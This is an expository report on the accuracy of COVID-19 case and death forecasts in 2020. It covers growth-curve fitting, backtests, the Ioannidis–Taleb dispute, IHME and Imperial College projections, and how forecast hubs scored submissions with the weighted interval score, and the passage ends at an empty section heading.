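To predict a peak, a forecaster also needs to know when growth will slow. In the logistic curve, this depends on the final total K, because new cases peak when the cumulative count reaches K/2. *Logistic growth model and modeling of factors for community case transmission* (2020) shows that while the count is far below K, the curve is almost identical to plain exponential growth, C₀ × e^(rt). K does not appear in that formula, so the early counts give almost no information about K.

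The table shows three logistic curves that start from 100 cases, with slightly different growth rates and very different final totals.

| | K = 20,000 | K = 200,000 | K = 2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate per day | 0.200 | 0.195 | 0.194 |
| Cases on day 5 | 270 | 265 | 264 |
| Cases on day 10 | 716 | 701 | 696 |
| Cases on day 15 | 1,834 | 1,847 | 1,834 |
| Cases on day 20 | 4,300 | 4,800 | 4,800 |
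| Cases on day 30 | 13,400 | 29,600 | 33,100 |
| Peak of new cases | day 26 | day 39 | day 51 |

Up to day 15, the curves differ by at most about 3%, which is less than the ordinary noise in daily case counts. A forecaster with 15 days of data could fit any of them, although the final totals differ by a factor of 100. By day 20, the smallest epidemic is 11% below the others, but a weekend with little testing could produce the same dip.

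In *Limits of Predicting Epidemic Outbreaks*, Prasse, Achterberg and Van Mieghem tested how small errors affect the estimated peak date. They added tiny random errors to an exact logistic curve, fitted a new curve to the early part, and repeated this 10,000 times. They concluded that a good fit to past data does not imply an accurate forecast, whichever algorithm the forecaster uses.

*Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that prediction becomes reliable once the count passes a third of the final total. The rule is hard to use because the forecaster doesn't know the final total. Once a symmetric curve has peaked, the forecaster can estimate the total by doubling the count at the peak. But epidemic curves often aren't symmetric. Italy's first wave, for example, declined more slowly than it rose.

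Researchers had met the same limit in earlier epidemics. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* applied a Richards curve to the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto and could detect the three turning points only 5 to 10 days after they occurred. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* examined the Zika outbreaks in Brazil in 2015 and 2016 and found that estimates of the final size became stable only when the data extended slightly beyond the turning point.

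At least one early forecast of a peak succeeded. *Tracking and forecasting milepost moments of the epidemic in the early-outbreak* describes a prediction on 2 February 2020 that the number of patients in hospital in mainland China outside Hubei would peak on 11 February, and reports that it did. The model allowed for the effect of government control. The timing also helped, because daily new cases peak before the number of patients, and new cases in those provinces were within a day or two of their peak.

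### The turning point in Spain

Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic*, showed how the problem affects a transmission model with a lockdown. Their model has no exposed group, but adds a group of susceptible people in confinement. Susceptible people enter confinement at a daily rate q and leave it, for essential jobs or in breach of the rules, at a daily rate p. In the long run, a share p/(p + q) of susceptible people remains outside confinement, and the reproduction number falls from R₀ to R₀ × p/(p + q). If that is still above 1, the lockdown slows the epidemic without stopping it.

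Researchers fitted a model to Spain's active cases from 1 to 29 March 2020. The country had closed its schools on 11 March and gone into lockdown on 14 March, and the growth of cases was visibly slowing. The researchers kept the whole range of parameter values compatible with the data instead of only the best-fitting ones. The epidemic peaked in 26% of the resulting projections and kept growing at a lower rate in the other 74%.

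The following table shows why the data were not enough to answer the question. The first column uses the median values from the team's fit (β = 0.425, q = 0.062, and a removal rate of 0.021 a day). The second column differs only in p.

| | p = 0.007 | p = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|
| Share outside confinement on 29 March | 36% | 34% |
| Growth of active cases on 29 March | 13% a day | 12% a day |
| Share outside confinement in the long run | 10% | 3% |
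| Long-run change in active cases | 2.2% growth a day | 0.8% decline a day |

After 18 days of confinement, the two epidemics look almost the same, but only one will peak. The parameters fit the reported counts but don't describe the virus realistically. They imply an R₀ of about 20, mainly because hospitals took weeks to report patients as recovered.

Spain's active cases peaked around 18 April. An event with a 26% probability happens about one time in four, so this doesn't prove the estimate wrong. Conditions had also changed. On 30 March, the day after the data ended, the government closed all non-essential businesses for two weeks, which Castro and colleagues thought might have played an important part. They submitted the paper on 23 April, after the peak, but reported that they had fitted the data in real time.

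Better data would have helped only partly. The team generated error-free data from their own model, using the median values, and fitted the model to only the growing phase. The futures compatible with these data still varied widely, and 3% of them wrongly showed the epidemic coming under control. Noise in the real counts therefore caused some of the doubt about whether Spain's epidemic would peak, in addition to the doubt caused by the mathematics. The team had also allowed p and q to take any value from 0 to 5 a day with equal probability, so reliable outside information about how many people were staying at home might have narrowed the range.

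Forecasts remained uncertain after the peak. When the team fitted data up to 18 April and up to 9 May, the ranges were narrower, but the actual counts diverged from the most likely forecast after about two weeks. Their estimate of when cases would fall below 1,000 spanned about three months, centred on the end of October 2020. By then Spain was in a second wave and had passed a million confirmed cases. The model did not include a term for the end of the lockdown.

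### A backtest on 253 regions

Castro and colleagues studied one country, while Gordeev, Singer and colleagues measured how forecast errors changed during the pandemic in 253 countries and regions (*Backtesting the predictability of COVID-19*, 2020). The team, from the software company H2O.ai, used Johns Hopkins data from 22 January to 22 June 2020. For each day from late February, they fitted their models only to data up to that day, forecast cumulative cases 7 and 28 days ahead, and compared the forecasts with the later counts.

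Three models were tested. The baseline assumed no new cases. The power-growth model assumed that each region's recent growth rate would decay over time. The third, SEIRD, was an SEIR model that counts deaths separately from recoveries.

Like Kriston, the team calculated the root mean squared error on the logarithms of the counts, so an error of 0.69 means a typical forecast was too high or too low by a factor of 2. The table gives approximate errors for the two growth models in regions with at least 100 cases.

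| Stage | Error, 7 days | As a factor | Error, 28 days | As a factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early March | 1.3 | 3.7 | 5 | 150 |
| Mid to late March | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| June | 0.1 to 0.2 | 1.1 to 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.6 |

If the main mistake in a forecast is a wrong growth rate, the logarithmic error should grow in proportion to the horizon and be four times as large at 28 days as at 7. It was 3.8 times as large in both early and late March, close to what compounding would produce. In early March the forecast growth rate was typically wrong by about 0.18 a day, about eight times the difference between the growth rates for doubling every 5 days and every 6 days.

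Errors were also smaller where there had been more cases. With very few cases, SEIRD was less accurate than the baseline, which forecast no growth. Once a region had reached 1,000 cases, the models were clearly more accurate than the baseline, and their errors kept falling as the count rose.

The amount of data explains only part of the improvement that Gordeev and colleagues attribute to it. The baseline's errors also fell, although the baseline isn't fitted to data. Its error is the growth in the cumulative total, which slowed as epidemics came under control and totals became large. Regions with many cases were usually also further into their epidemics. The backtest doesn't separate these effects, so a new, fast-growing wave could have been hard to forecast even in a region with a long record.

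The early errors may even be understated. The team refined the power-growth model over five public forecasting competitions that spring, then applied the final version to the whole period, including early March, when that version did not yet exist. The model's parameters came only from past data, but its form reflected what the team had learned later.

### Growth curves in 28 countries

Much of the error in March came from forecasts that extended exponential growth. Blanco, Stafford and colleagues (2020), in *Prospective Prediction of Future SARS-CoV-2 Infections Using Empirical Data*, asked whether a slower curve would have done better. They compared several curves in 28 countries:

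- exponential, N = N₀ × e^(kt)
- quadratic, N = At² + Bt + C
- simple square, N = At² + C
- Gompertz, an S-shaped curve that levels off more slowly than the logistic

Here N is cumulative cases and t is days since the outbreak began. The team also tried the logistic curve but found it hard to fit to early data.

The doubling time of a quadratic curve keeps getting longer. If cases grow as t², they double in about 4 days from day 10 but in about 12 days from day 30. The model therefore assumes a slowdown, with no reason given for it.

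Blanco and colleagues forecast the total on a final date, which was 1 June or earlier. They made their first forecast from the first five days of data, then made a new one with each added day. They counted a forecast as accurate if it was between half and twice the outcome. The last two columns of the table give the lowest and highest forecast for the median country, as a multiple of the outcome.

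| Curve | Average days ahead with accurate forecasts | Lowest forecast | Highest forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 15 | 1.14 | 50,000 |
| Gompertz | 28 | 0.02 | 200 |
| Quadratic | 36 | 0.09 | 1.33 |
| Simple square | 37 | 0.24 | 1.12 |

Exponential forecasts made more than 14 days ahead were more than double the outcome in 17 of the 28 countries. In 15 countries, at least one forecast was more than 10,000 times too high. From Portugal's first ten days of data, the exponential curve predicted 34 million cases, over three times the country's population. The quadratic curve predicted 24,957, and the observed total was 23,683.

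Portugal had about 1,000 confirmed cases on 21 March, at the end of those ten days, and the forecast was for 24 April. To reach 34 million, cases would have had to double every 2.3 days for 34 days. They doubled about every 7 days on average. The forecast growth rate was too high by about 0.2 a day, close to the typical error in the backtest for early March.

The quadratic curve's forecasts were often far too low, which the paper's emphasis on overestimates obscures. According to its supplementary tables, at least one quadratic forecast was less than a tenth of the outcome in 15 countries. The lowest forecasts were about 1/200 of the outcome for Belgium and 1/100 for Switzerland.

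### Why growth was slower than exponential

The quadratic curve may have succeeded because of control measures, changes in people's behaviour, or the choice of countries and dates. Blanco and colleagues said they had fitted the part of each epidemic before mitigation took effect, but their fitting periods ran well into the lockdowns. Italy's period ended on 9 April, a month after the national lockdown began, and the United Kingdom's ended on 6 May, six weeks after its lockdown began. China's ended on 14 February, three weeks after Wuhan was closed off and two days after Hubei changed its case definition.

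Lockdowns therefore probably caused much of the slowdown. In support of this, *Challenges in control of Covid-19* found steady doubling in Europe before the measures began, and in the Spanish model confinement alone slows exponential growth.

But Sweden's case count also grew more slowly than exponentially, even though the country had no general lockdown. A quadratic curve fitted the count closely from 5 March to 30 May, while the worst exponential forecast was too high by a factor of 19 billion. Voluntary distancing probably explains part of the slower growth, and limited early testing may explain another part, because a count capped by the number of tests can't grow exponentially for long. *Challenges in control of Covid-19* notes that exponential growth can easily look slower than it is if the share of infections reported declines.

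The shape might also come from how the virus spreads. *Piecewise quadratic growth during the 2019 novel coronavirus epidemic*, by Axel Brandenburg, one of Blanco's co-authors, found quadratic growth in China from 20 January, three days before Wuhan locked down. If infections spread outwards from a cluster at a constant speed, the infected area grows with the square of time. But Chinese counts in those weeks depended heavily on changing case definitions and testing, so they are weak evidence for any particular curve.

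The choice of countries and dates also favoured the quadratic curve. Blanco and colleagues chose the countries with the most reported cases in mid-March, plus Russia. Most of these had early outbreaks and responded with strict measures, and 20 of the 28 had visibly slowed their epidemics by 1 June. The team also ended a country's forecast period when the quadratic curve stopped fitting well, which excluded dates on which that curve would have failed.

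In Brazil, by contrast, cases were still rising quickly, and the exponential curve fitted the count better than the quadratic. Its forecasts were accurate from 33 days ahead, compared with 29 for the quadratic. Yet exponential forecasts made from Brazil's first days of data were millions of times too high. Growth had slowed early and then continued at a lower but steady rate, with cases doubling about every 12 days. This is the second outcome in Castro and colleagues' model, in which measures slow an epidemic without stopping it. In such a country, a quadratic forecast will eventually be too low, as the straight-line ARIMA forecasts were for India.

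Blanco and colleagues wanted an accurate forecast of cases without intervention, so that governments could judge whether their measures worked. They argued that exponential forecasts make useless measures look effective, because fewer cases occur than predicted. But a quadratic curve fitted to case counts from weeks of lockdown already includes much of the lockdown's effect, so a government that compared later counts with it would underestimate what the measures had achieved.

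## Summer 2020: the dispute over whether forecasting had failed

By June 2020, people outside the modelling teams were arguing publicly about why so many forecasts had missed. On 14 June the International Institute of Forecasters, the society behind the *International Journal of Forecasting*, posted two opposing essays on its website. John Ioannidis, a professor of medicine at Stanford, wrote one with the statisticians Sally Cripps and Martin Tanner. Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about extreme risks, wrote the other. Longer versions of both later appeared in the journal. *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis* (International Institute of Forecasters, 2020) reports that Ioannidis thought governments needed forecasts but had received unreliable ones, while Taleb objected to basing government decisions on single-number forecasts at all. The dispute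 was mostly about deaths and hospital beds, which governments were trying to plan for, rather than cases.

### The case against the forecasters

In *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020) argued that forecasting had largely failed despite skilled modellers and sophisticated tools. They also blamed it for harm, saying that hospitals had cleared wards for patients who never came and doctors had delayed cancer treatment. The table shows some of their examples.

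| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| United States, 27 March: 100 million cases within four weeks | about 0.9 million confirmed |
| New York state, March: up to 140,000 hospital beds and 40,000 intensive-care beds | 18,569 patients in hospital and 4,908 in intensive care on 10 April |
| United States, early May: 200,000 new cases a day by the end of the month | 20,724 on 31 May |
| United States, early May: 350,000 deaths by the end of June if states reopened | 122,700 |
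| Georgia, 24 April: more than 23,000 deaths after reopening | 896 in the first month |
| United Kingdom, 2009 swine flu: 3,100 to 65,000 deaths | 457 |

In "Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed", John Ioannidis, Sally Cripps and Martin Tanner listed thirteen causes of the failure. They argued that early estimates of the fatality rate and R₀ were too high, that different sources of data disagreed, and that many models assumed everyone mixes equally, which exaggerates how many people catch the virus before immunity stops its growth. Small errors in growth rates became large errors in forecasts, a problem they considered impossible to fix. They also blamed unpublished code, teams without infectious-disease specialists, pressure to agree with prevailing opinion, and the greater attention that extreme forecasts receive.

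They recommended better data, published code, and probabilities for the whole range of outcomes instead of a single number. They wanted modellers to keep checking their models against new data, and governments to weigh the effects of lockdowns on other diseases and the economy. They did not want to abandon epidemic models, and they conceded that criticising a model is far easier than building one.

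The causes related to data and compounding fit the record of the earlier case forecasts well. The evidence for the social causes is weaker, since the paper names no team that adjusted its results to match prevailing opinion. Ioannidis and colleagues also took most of their examples from news coverage, and nearly all of these forecasts were too high. These examples can show that some forecasts failed badly, but not how often forecasts failed or whether they were usually too high or too low.

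### What the original forecasts assumed

The Georgia example compares a projection for the summer with one month of deaths. Massachusetts General Hospital's *New Online COVID-19 Model Reveals How Lifting or Extending Different Social-Distancing Measures* (2020) projects more than 23,000 deaths if the state gradually lifted its restrictions over the next month, and about 2,000 if it kept them until July. According to 11Alive's *COVID-19 simulator sees a second wave of cases in Georgia*, a local television report, the model projected the 23,000 deaths "by August" and the team expected a spike two to three months after reopening. The 896 deaths in the first month are therefore weak evidence about the projection's accuracy.

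By August, the projection was still four to six times higher than Georgia's death toll. The state had 3,984 deaths by 5 August, according to the Georgia Emergency Management Agency's *Situation Report #139* (2020), and 5,632 by 31 August, according to 11Alive's *Coronavirus in Georgia*. But Turgay Ayer, one of the modellers, explained in WSB-TV's *New research model predicts second COVID-19 wave in Georgia* that the numbers were based on people behaving as they had before the pandemic, and would be lower if people kept their distance and wore masks. The projection therefore described a scenario whose conditions did not occur.

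Some, but not all, projections for Georgia that allowed for distancing did better. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that one model, which assumed many Georgians would stay at home, projected nearly 5,000 deaths by August. That was about 25% too high. Scientific American's *We're in the Calm before a New Storm of COVID-19 Infections* gave a range of 6,000 to 18,000 deaths by August, depending on how strictly people kept their distance. The state had 4,727 deaths by 17 August, so even the lower end was too high.

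One forecast that Ioannidis and colleagues listed as a failure came true. On 10 June, Ashish Jha, the director of the Harvard Global Health Institute, told CNN that the United States would pass 200,000 deaths sometime in September, even if daily deaths stayed between 800 and 1,000. Ioannidis and colleagues objected that daily deaths had fallen to 601 two weeks later. In the version the journal accepted in August, they noted that deaths had risen again but kept the forecast in their table. The country passed 200,000 deaths in late September, as the Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported.

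The New York figures were upper limits, not forecasts of what would happen. The newspaper article that Ioannidis and colleagues quote says the state "might need up to" 140,000 beds, and calls the larger numbers the darkest expectations. Actual use was about an eighth of the 140,000, so planners who prepared for the upper limit greatly over-prepared. The June version of the paper also misreported the 140,000 hospital beds as intensive-care beds, an error the team corrected in August. In an earlier draft, they had attributed a projection of 50 to 150,000 British deaths to foot-and-mouth disease instead of BSE (mad cow disease).

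The examples about US cases are stronger. The forecast of 100 million cases came from Ezekiel Emanuel, a physician and health-policy expert, who expected cases to double every four days. Seven doublings in four weeks multiply cases by 128, so reaching 100 million would have required about 780,000 infections at the start and no slowdown, although many states were already shutting down. Even if there were ten infections for every confirmed case, the country had only about 9 million infections after four weeks. The projection of 200,000 new cases a day came from an internal government document. It was almost ten times too high less than four weeks after the press reported it.

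The projection of 350,000 deaths came from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. The group attributed 233,000 of those deaths to reopening, which leaves 117,000 without it. States did reopen, but the actual number was 122,700, within 5% of the figure without reopening. Many people probably stayed cautious after the rules changed, as Georgians seem to have done.

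### Ioannidis's own forecast

Ioannidis had also made a forecast, and it was far too low. On 9 April, CNN and the *Washington Post* quoted his estimate that COVID-19 would cause fewer than 40,000 deaths in the United States that season. The country passed 40,000 deaths about ten days later and had three times as many by the end of June.

He explained the error in the June paper. He blamed himself for "behaving like an expert" by giving a number instead of stressing the uncertainty. He had also overlooked weekend reporting delays and a broader official definition of a COVID-19 death, and had not imagined that nursing homes were still unprotected.

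Critics also said Ioannidis had forecast 10,000 US deaths in an opinion article he published on 17 March. Ioannidis and colleagues replied that the article had given 10,000 deaths as one extreme and tens of millions as the other, to show how little anyone knew. This defence is fair, but it applies equally to the Georgia projection, which was also one of several scenarios.

### A bell curve for deaths

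The most influential American forecasts came from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington, which the White House often cited. Because testing varied so much between places, the institute modelled deaths rather than cases. Its first model, from late March, had no susceptible or infectious groups. It fitted this curve to the cumulative death rate:

D(t) = (p/2) × [1 + erf(α(t − β))]

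Here p is the final death rate, β is the day daily deaths peak, and α sets how quickly the curve rises. The error function, erf, rises from −1 to 1 in an S shape, so daily deaths follow a bell curve and fall exactly as fast as they rose.

Most places had too few deaths to show when the curve would flatten, and it had flattened only in Wuhan. The team therefore estimated the effect of social distancing largely from Wuhan. They assumed that every US state would adopt strict distancing within a week and keep it in place throughout the epidemic.

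The table compares IHME's projections of US deaths by early August with the 157,416 deaths the Georgia agency listed for the country on 5 August.

| Projection made | Deaths (range) | Error | Outcome within range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late March | 81,114 (38,242 to 162,106) | 48% too low | yes, barely |
| 17 April | 60,308 (34,063 to 140,381) | 62% too low | no |
| 29 April | 72,400 (59,300 to 114,200) | 54% too low | no |
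| 4 May | 134,475 (95,092 to 242,890) | 15% too low | yes |
| 10 May | 137,184 (102,783 to 223,489) | 13% too low | yes |

In early April, the institute cut its projection from about 84,000 deaths to 60,400, according to Live Science's *Why a highly-cited coronavirus model now projects thousands fewer US deaths*. The new projection was further from the actual number of deaths.

The assumption about distancing did not hold. SouthGATV's *Adjusted coronavirus model predicts fewer people in US will need hospitals* notes that the model assumed closures would continue until August, while federal guidance ran only to 30 April. IHME reported that its director, Christopher Murray, had warned with the first release that the epidemic would become dramatically worse if people relaxed.

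Reopening can't explain the April errors, though. By 29 April the country had recorded 60,475 deaths, according to GeekWire, more than the institute had projected on 17 April for the whole period to August. The first states had only just begun to reopen, and people infected afterwards would have died weeks later. The bell curve is a more likely cause, because deaths declined much more slowly than they had risen, as cases did in Italy. The first version projected that daily deaths would fall below 10 between 31 May and 6 June, but 731 people died on 1 June.

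IHME said its 4 May revision of the model accounted for people's movements and the easing of restrictions in 31 states. The projection nearly doubled in five days. Its remaining error was small for a three-month horizon, but the total included about 70,000 deaths that had already occurred in the country. The projection of later deaths was about 26% too low.

### Four models in New York

Chin, Samia and colleagues (2020), in *A Case Study in Model Failure*, tested four models' predictions of daily deaths in New York state between 25 March and 5 June. Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner were among the co-authors. The models came from IHME, the independent data scientist Youyang Gu, the University of Texas at Austin and Los Alamos National Laboratory. Only 10.2% of the predictions fell within 10% of the deaths recorded in the data each team had used to build its model.

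That is a poor result, but the test was hard. Even if a forecaster knew that 100 deaths were expected on a given day, the actual number would differ by more than 10% about three times in ten, by chance alone. Irregular reporting adds more noise. The three data sources the teams used differed substantially, and one had a negative number of deaths for 19 April because of a correction. Weekly totals would have removed some of this noise. The study didn't compare the models with a naive baseline, so it doesn't show whether they were better than repeating the latest count.

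The prediction intervals are stronger evidence of failure, because they should have allowed for noise and missed only about 5% of outcomes.

| Model | Outcomes outside the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| IHME, forecasts of 24 to 31 March | 45.7% |
| IHME, forecasts of 3 April to 3 May | 26.0% |
| IHME, forecasts from 4 May | 47.4% |
| Gu | 31.1% |
| Texas | 14.6% one day ahead, 67.5% fourteen days ahead |
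| Los Alamos | 40.0% one day ahead, 9.1% fourteen days ahead |

The middle IHME version did better mainly because its intervals were very wide, roughly 300 to 2,000 deaths a day. Los Alamos had the best coverage at longer horizons, but it started forecasting only on 16 April, after New York had made its main decisions.

IHME also forecast how many intensive-care beds New York would need. All the forecasts it made from 25 to 31 March were too high for 1 April, and their intervals did not include the actual number despite being 5,000 to 15,000 beds wide. From the third week of April the forecasts were too low, and in late April the model forecast that intensive-care use would reach zero by mid-May.

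### Imperial College's scenarios

The best-known British projections came from a team at Imperial College London led by the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson. For their report of 16 March, they simulated individuals in homes, schools and workplaces, with an R₀ of 2.4 in the main version. Projected deaths in Great Britain varied widely depending on the measures taken.

| Scenario | Deaths |
|---|---|
| No measures and no change in behaviour | 510,000 |
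| Isolating cases, quarantining their households and distancing for people over 70 | about 250,000 |
| Isolation, household quarantine, distancing for everyone, and closed schools and universities, whenever cases rose | under 10,000 to almost 50,000 over two years |

The team projected 2.2 million deaths in the United States if there were no measures or changes in behaviour. They called that unlikely, so the largest figures were scenarios rather than forecasts. Britain went into lockdown a week after the report.

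The model assumed that people would have fewer contacts and calculated how far deaths would fall as a result. Ioannidis and colleagues treated the fall itself as an assumption. They objected that the model had measures cutting deaths 25-fold, from 510,000 to 20,000, while studies of the 1918 influenza pandemic suggested a reduction of only 10% to 20%. Deaths fall by a large factor once the reproduction number is below 1, which requires preventing 58% of transmission if R₀ is 2.4. It was uncertain whether people would cut their contacts that much and for how long.

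The figure of 20,000 deaths was too low. The United Kingdom had recorded more than 70,000 by the end of 2020, despite the lockdown and later restrictions.

After the team released its code, some software engineers called it unreliable. A researcher at the University of Cambridge then ran it and reproduced the report's main results. This showed that the published numbers came from the model, but not that the model's assumptions were right. In October 2020, a team at the University of Edinburgh found that the model would have forecast the first wave well with an R₀ of about 3.5. This is evidence against the claim that early estimates of R₀ were generally too high, at least for Britain. But the Edinburgh team already knew the outcome when they found that value, so their result isn't a successful forecast.

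The Edinburgh simulations also suggested that closing schools could increase total deaths by postponing infections to a later wave. Another team found that 19 of the model's 940 parameters mattered most, and that the model could amplify uncertainty about them by up to 300% in its results. The team's simulations matched recorded deaths poorly, so the model had problems besides uncertain inputs.

### Why a single number can mislead

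Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) argued in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, the journal version of Taleb's essay, that both the forecasters and their critics were wrong. In their view, a single number is a poor description of a pandemic's possible size even if it turns out to be correct.

A quantity is fat-tailed if extreme values are rare but so large that they dominate the average. For large x, the probability that the quantity exceeds x is roughly proportional to x^(−α), and a smaller α means a fatter tail. If α is 1 or less, the average is infinite. In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020), Cirillo and Taleb estimated an α below 1 for deaths from epidemics over the past 2,500 years.

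Exponential growth can produce a fat tail from ordinary uncertainty about the growth rate. If an epidemic multiplies by X = e^r, and the probability that r exceeds s is e^(−λs), then the probability that X exceeds x is the probability that r exceeds ln x, which is e^(−λ ln x) = x^(−λ). Taleb and colleagues simulated this with λ = ½. Half of the outcomes are then below 4, but one in ten is above 100, one in a hundred is above 10,000, and one in a thousand is above a million. A government can learn almost nothing about the risk from the median of 4, and the average of any sample depends on whether it includes one of the huge outcomes.

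An epidemic can't infect more people than the population contains, so the true average size is finite. The argument also applies mainly to how large a new pandemic might become. It matters much less for the number of cases a country will confirm next week, because growth can change only a limited amount in a few days.

Ioannidis and colleagues agreed that pandemics are fat-tailed but replied that serious modellers don't rely on single numbers. Even when a quantity has no finite average, a forecaster can give the probability that it will fall between two values. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020), agreed with Taleb that "point forecasts are close to useless", but added that forecasting whole distributions is very hard.

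The two sides also disagreed about the historical data. Ioannidis and colleagues argued that the 72 epidemics Cirillo and Taleb used were the most famous ones, and that historians had missed thousands of smaller outbreaks. Taleb and colleagues answered that the study deliberately covered only events with more than 1,000 deaths, and that random selections of 30 of the 72 also gave an α below 1. This shows that the estimate does not depend on a few events, but it could still be biased because every selection comes from the same list. If historians were more likely to record larger epidemics, the tail would look fatter than it is.

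The two groups differed most over what governments should do. Taleb and colleagues wanted them to act early against any risk that can multiply, without waiting for better data. Ioannidis and colleagues accepted short lockdowns while the danger was unknown, but asked whether governments should prepare for a worst case with a 0.1% chance or a 0.001% chance, and at what cost. Knowing that a risk has fat tails isn't enough to settle this, because deciding how much to spend on precaution requires judging how likely the extreme outcome is.

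### Forecasts that change the outcome

Taleb and colleagues also argued that a forecast cannot be fairly judged by its accuracy if people act on it. They gave the example of Anthony Fauci, the US government's leading infectious-disease expert, who said on 30 June that the country could reach 100,000 new cases a day. They read this as a warning of what would happen without action. Daily cases nevertheless passed 100,000 for the first time in early November.

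Ioannidis and colleagues feared that scientists would excuse any forecast that was too high by arguing that measures had prevented the predicted outcome. The concern was reasonable. Outcomes can fall below a forecast whether the forecast was bad or a disaster was prevented, so the gap is not evidence that measures caused it.

Better evidence would start with a projection, made beforehand, of what would happen with and without measures, and would show that decision-makers acted because of it. The Imperial report included such projections. Press accounts credited it with persuading the British government to adopt stricter measures, but ministers could also see hospitals filling in Italy and might have acted anyway.

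The projection without measures should also match the early data until the measures take effect, and transmission should then fall at the expected time. The same model should come close to the outcome when it is run with the measures people actually followed, using parameter values chosen without knowledge of that outcome. The Edinburgh re-run passes only part of this test because it used an R₀ chosen afterwards.

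Comparisons between places help to separate the effects of government measures from those of voluntary changes in behavior. Sweden had no general lockdown, yet its early intensive-care projections were also several times too high. Voluntary changes may have prevented the projected epidemic, or the projections may have been too high to begin with. Either way, lockdowns can't be assumed to explain the whole gap between projections and outcomes in countries that imposed them.

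In June 2020, Imperial researchers estimated that control measures had prevented about 3 million deaths in 11 European countries by early May. Their model let transmission change only when governments introduced measures, so it attributed the effect of any voluntary change in behavior at about the same time to those measures. *Estimating the impact of school closures on the COVID-19 dynamics* later simulated the epidemic in 74 countries, with schools open and with schools closed. By its median estimates, closing schools cut deaths most in Thailand, by 73%, but raised them by 7% in the United Kingdom. These are also model results, since nobody observed the same country under both policies.

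Forecasts can also make outcomes worse. On 25 March, New York directed nursing homes to accept COVID-19 patients from hospitals, which expected to run out of beds. Chin and colleagues reported that hospitals discharged more than 4,500 such patients to nursing homes, where over 5,800 people died. They and Ioannidis's team blamed the decision partly on the exaggerated bed forecasts. The total doesn't show how many of those deaths the transfers caused, because staff and visitors could also have brought in the virus.

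## From late 2020: many teams scored by the same rules

Ioannidis and colleagues had asked modellers to publish probabilities instead of single numbers and to keep checking them against new data. A system for doing this had existed since April 2020, when the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, a public archive to which teams sent weekly forecasts in a common format. A hub for Germany and Poland was running by October 2020, and the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control started one for 32 European countries in 2021.

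The hubs made forecasts easier to judge. Teams submitted them before the outcome was known and forecast the same quantities, such as the deaths reported in a state from Sunday to Saturday, usually one to four weeks ahead. The organisers announced which record they would use as the outcome. Each team gave a set of quantiles, the values below which it expected the outcome to fall with stated probabilities, rather than a single number. The US hub asked for 23 quantiles for deaths and seven for cases.

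The organisers also ran two models of their own. The baseline model predicted that the latest week's count would repeat, with intervals based on past week-to-week changes in the count. The ensemble model combined the submitted forecasts, at first by taking their mean at each quantile and from late July 2020 by taking their median.

*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) reports that 6% of the death forecasts it evaluated were submitted or corrected more than a day after the deadline. The teams said they were fixing coding errors and had not used later data. The hub asked for unconditional forecasts, which allow for every way that policy and behaviour might change, but most models assumed a particular course.

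### The weighted interval score

The hubs needed a score that rewards a forecast for being close and also for being honest about its uncertainty. They used the weighted interval score (WIS), which Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021) describe in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*. It starts with a score for each prediction interval. If the interval runs from l to u and should miss the outcome with probability α, then

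IS = (u − l) + (2/α) × d

Here d is the distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval, or zero if it falls inside. A forecaster therefore pays for a wide interval and pays more for a miss, especially when the interval was supposed to be nearly certain. With K intervals, a median forecast m and an outcome y, the full score is

WIS = [½|y − m| + Σ(αₖ/2) × ISₖ] / (K + ½)

Lower scores are better. The score is in the same units as the data, and for a single-number forecast it equals the absolute error.

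The invented model from the start of the report forecast 3,000 new cases, with a 95% interval of 2,000 to 4,000. Suppose it also gave a 50% interval of 2,650 to 3,350. The authorities then confirmed 1,500 cases.

| Part | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Median | ½ × 1,500 | 750 |
| 50% interval | 0.25 × (700 + 4 × 1,150) | 1,325 |
| 95% interval | 0.025 × (2,000 + 40 × 500) | 550 |
| WIS | 2,625 / 2.5 | 1,050 |

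The next table compares this forecast with a version whose intervals are twice as wide, and with a baseline that forecast 2,000 cases.

| Forecast | 50% interval | 95% interval | WIS if 1,500 cases occur | WIS if 3,000 occur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 2,650 to 3,350 | 2,000 to 4,000 | 1,050 | 90 |
| Model with wider intervals | 2,300 to 3,700 | 1,000 to 5,000 | 800 | 180 |
| Baseline | 1,600 to 2,400 | 800 to 3,200 | 244 | 544 |

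Wider intervals improve a forecast's score when the median is badly wrong and worsen it when the median is right. The scoring rule is what statisticians call proper, meaning that forecasters can't improve their score on average by claiming more or less certainty than they have.

Scores grow with the size of the epidemic, so evaluators usually report a relative WIS, in which the baseline scores 1 and lower is better. In the example, the model's relative WIS is 1,050/244, or 4.3. Because teams skipped different weeks and places, evaluators compare each pair of models only on forecasts that both made, then combine the results.

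Another proper score might rank forecasts differently. Bracher, Ray and colleagues compared two forecasts of a count that turned out to be 190. The first had a mean of 60 and a wide spread, and the second had a mean of 80 and a narrower spread. The first did slightly better on the logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability given to the actual outcome. The second did better on the WIS, where lower is better, scoring 88.9 to the first's 105.3 according to a 2022 correction. If the count were hospital beds, the second forecast would have been more useful, because its pessimistic estimate was 128 beds and the first's was 118.

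### Forecasts of deaths

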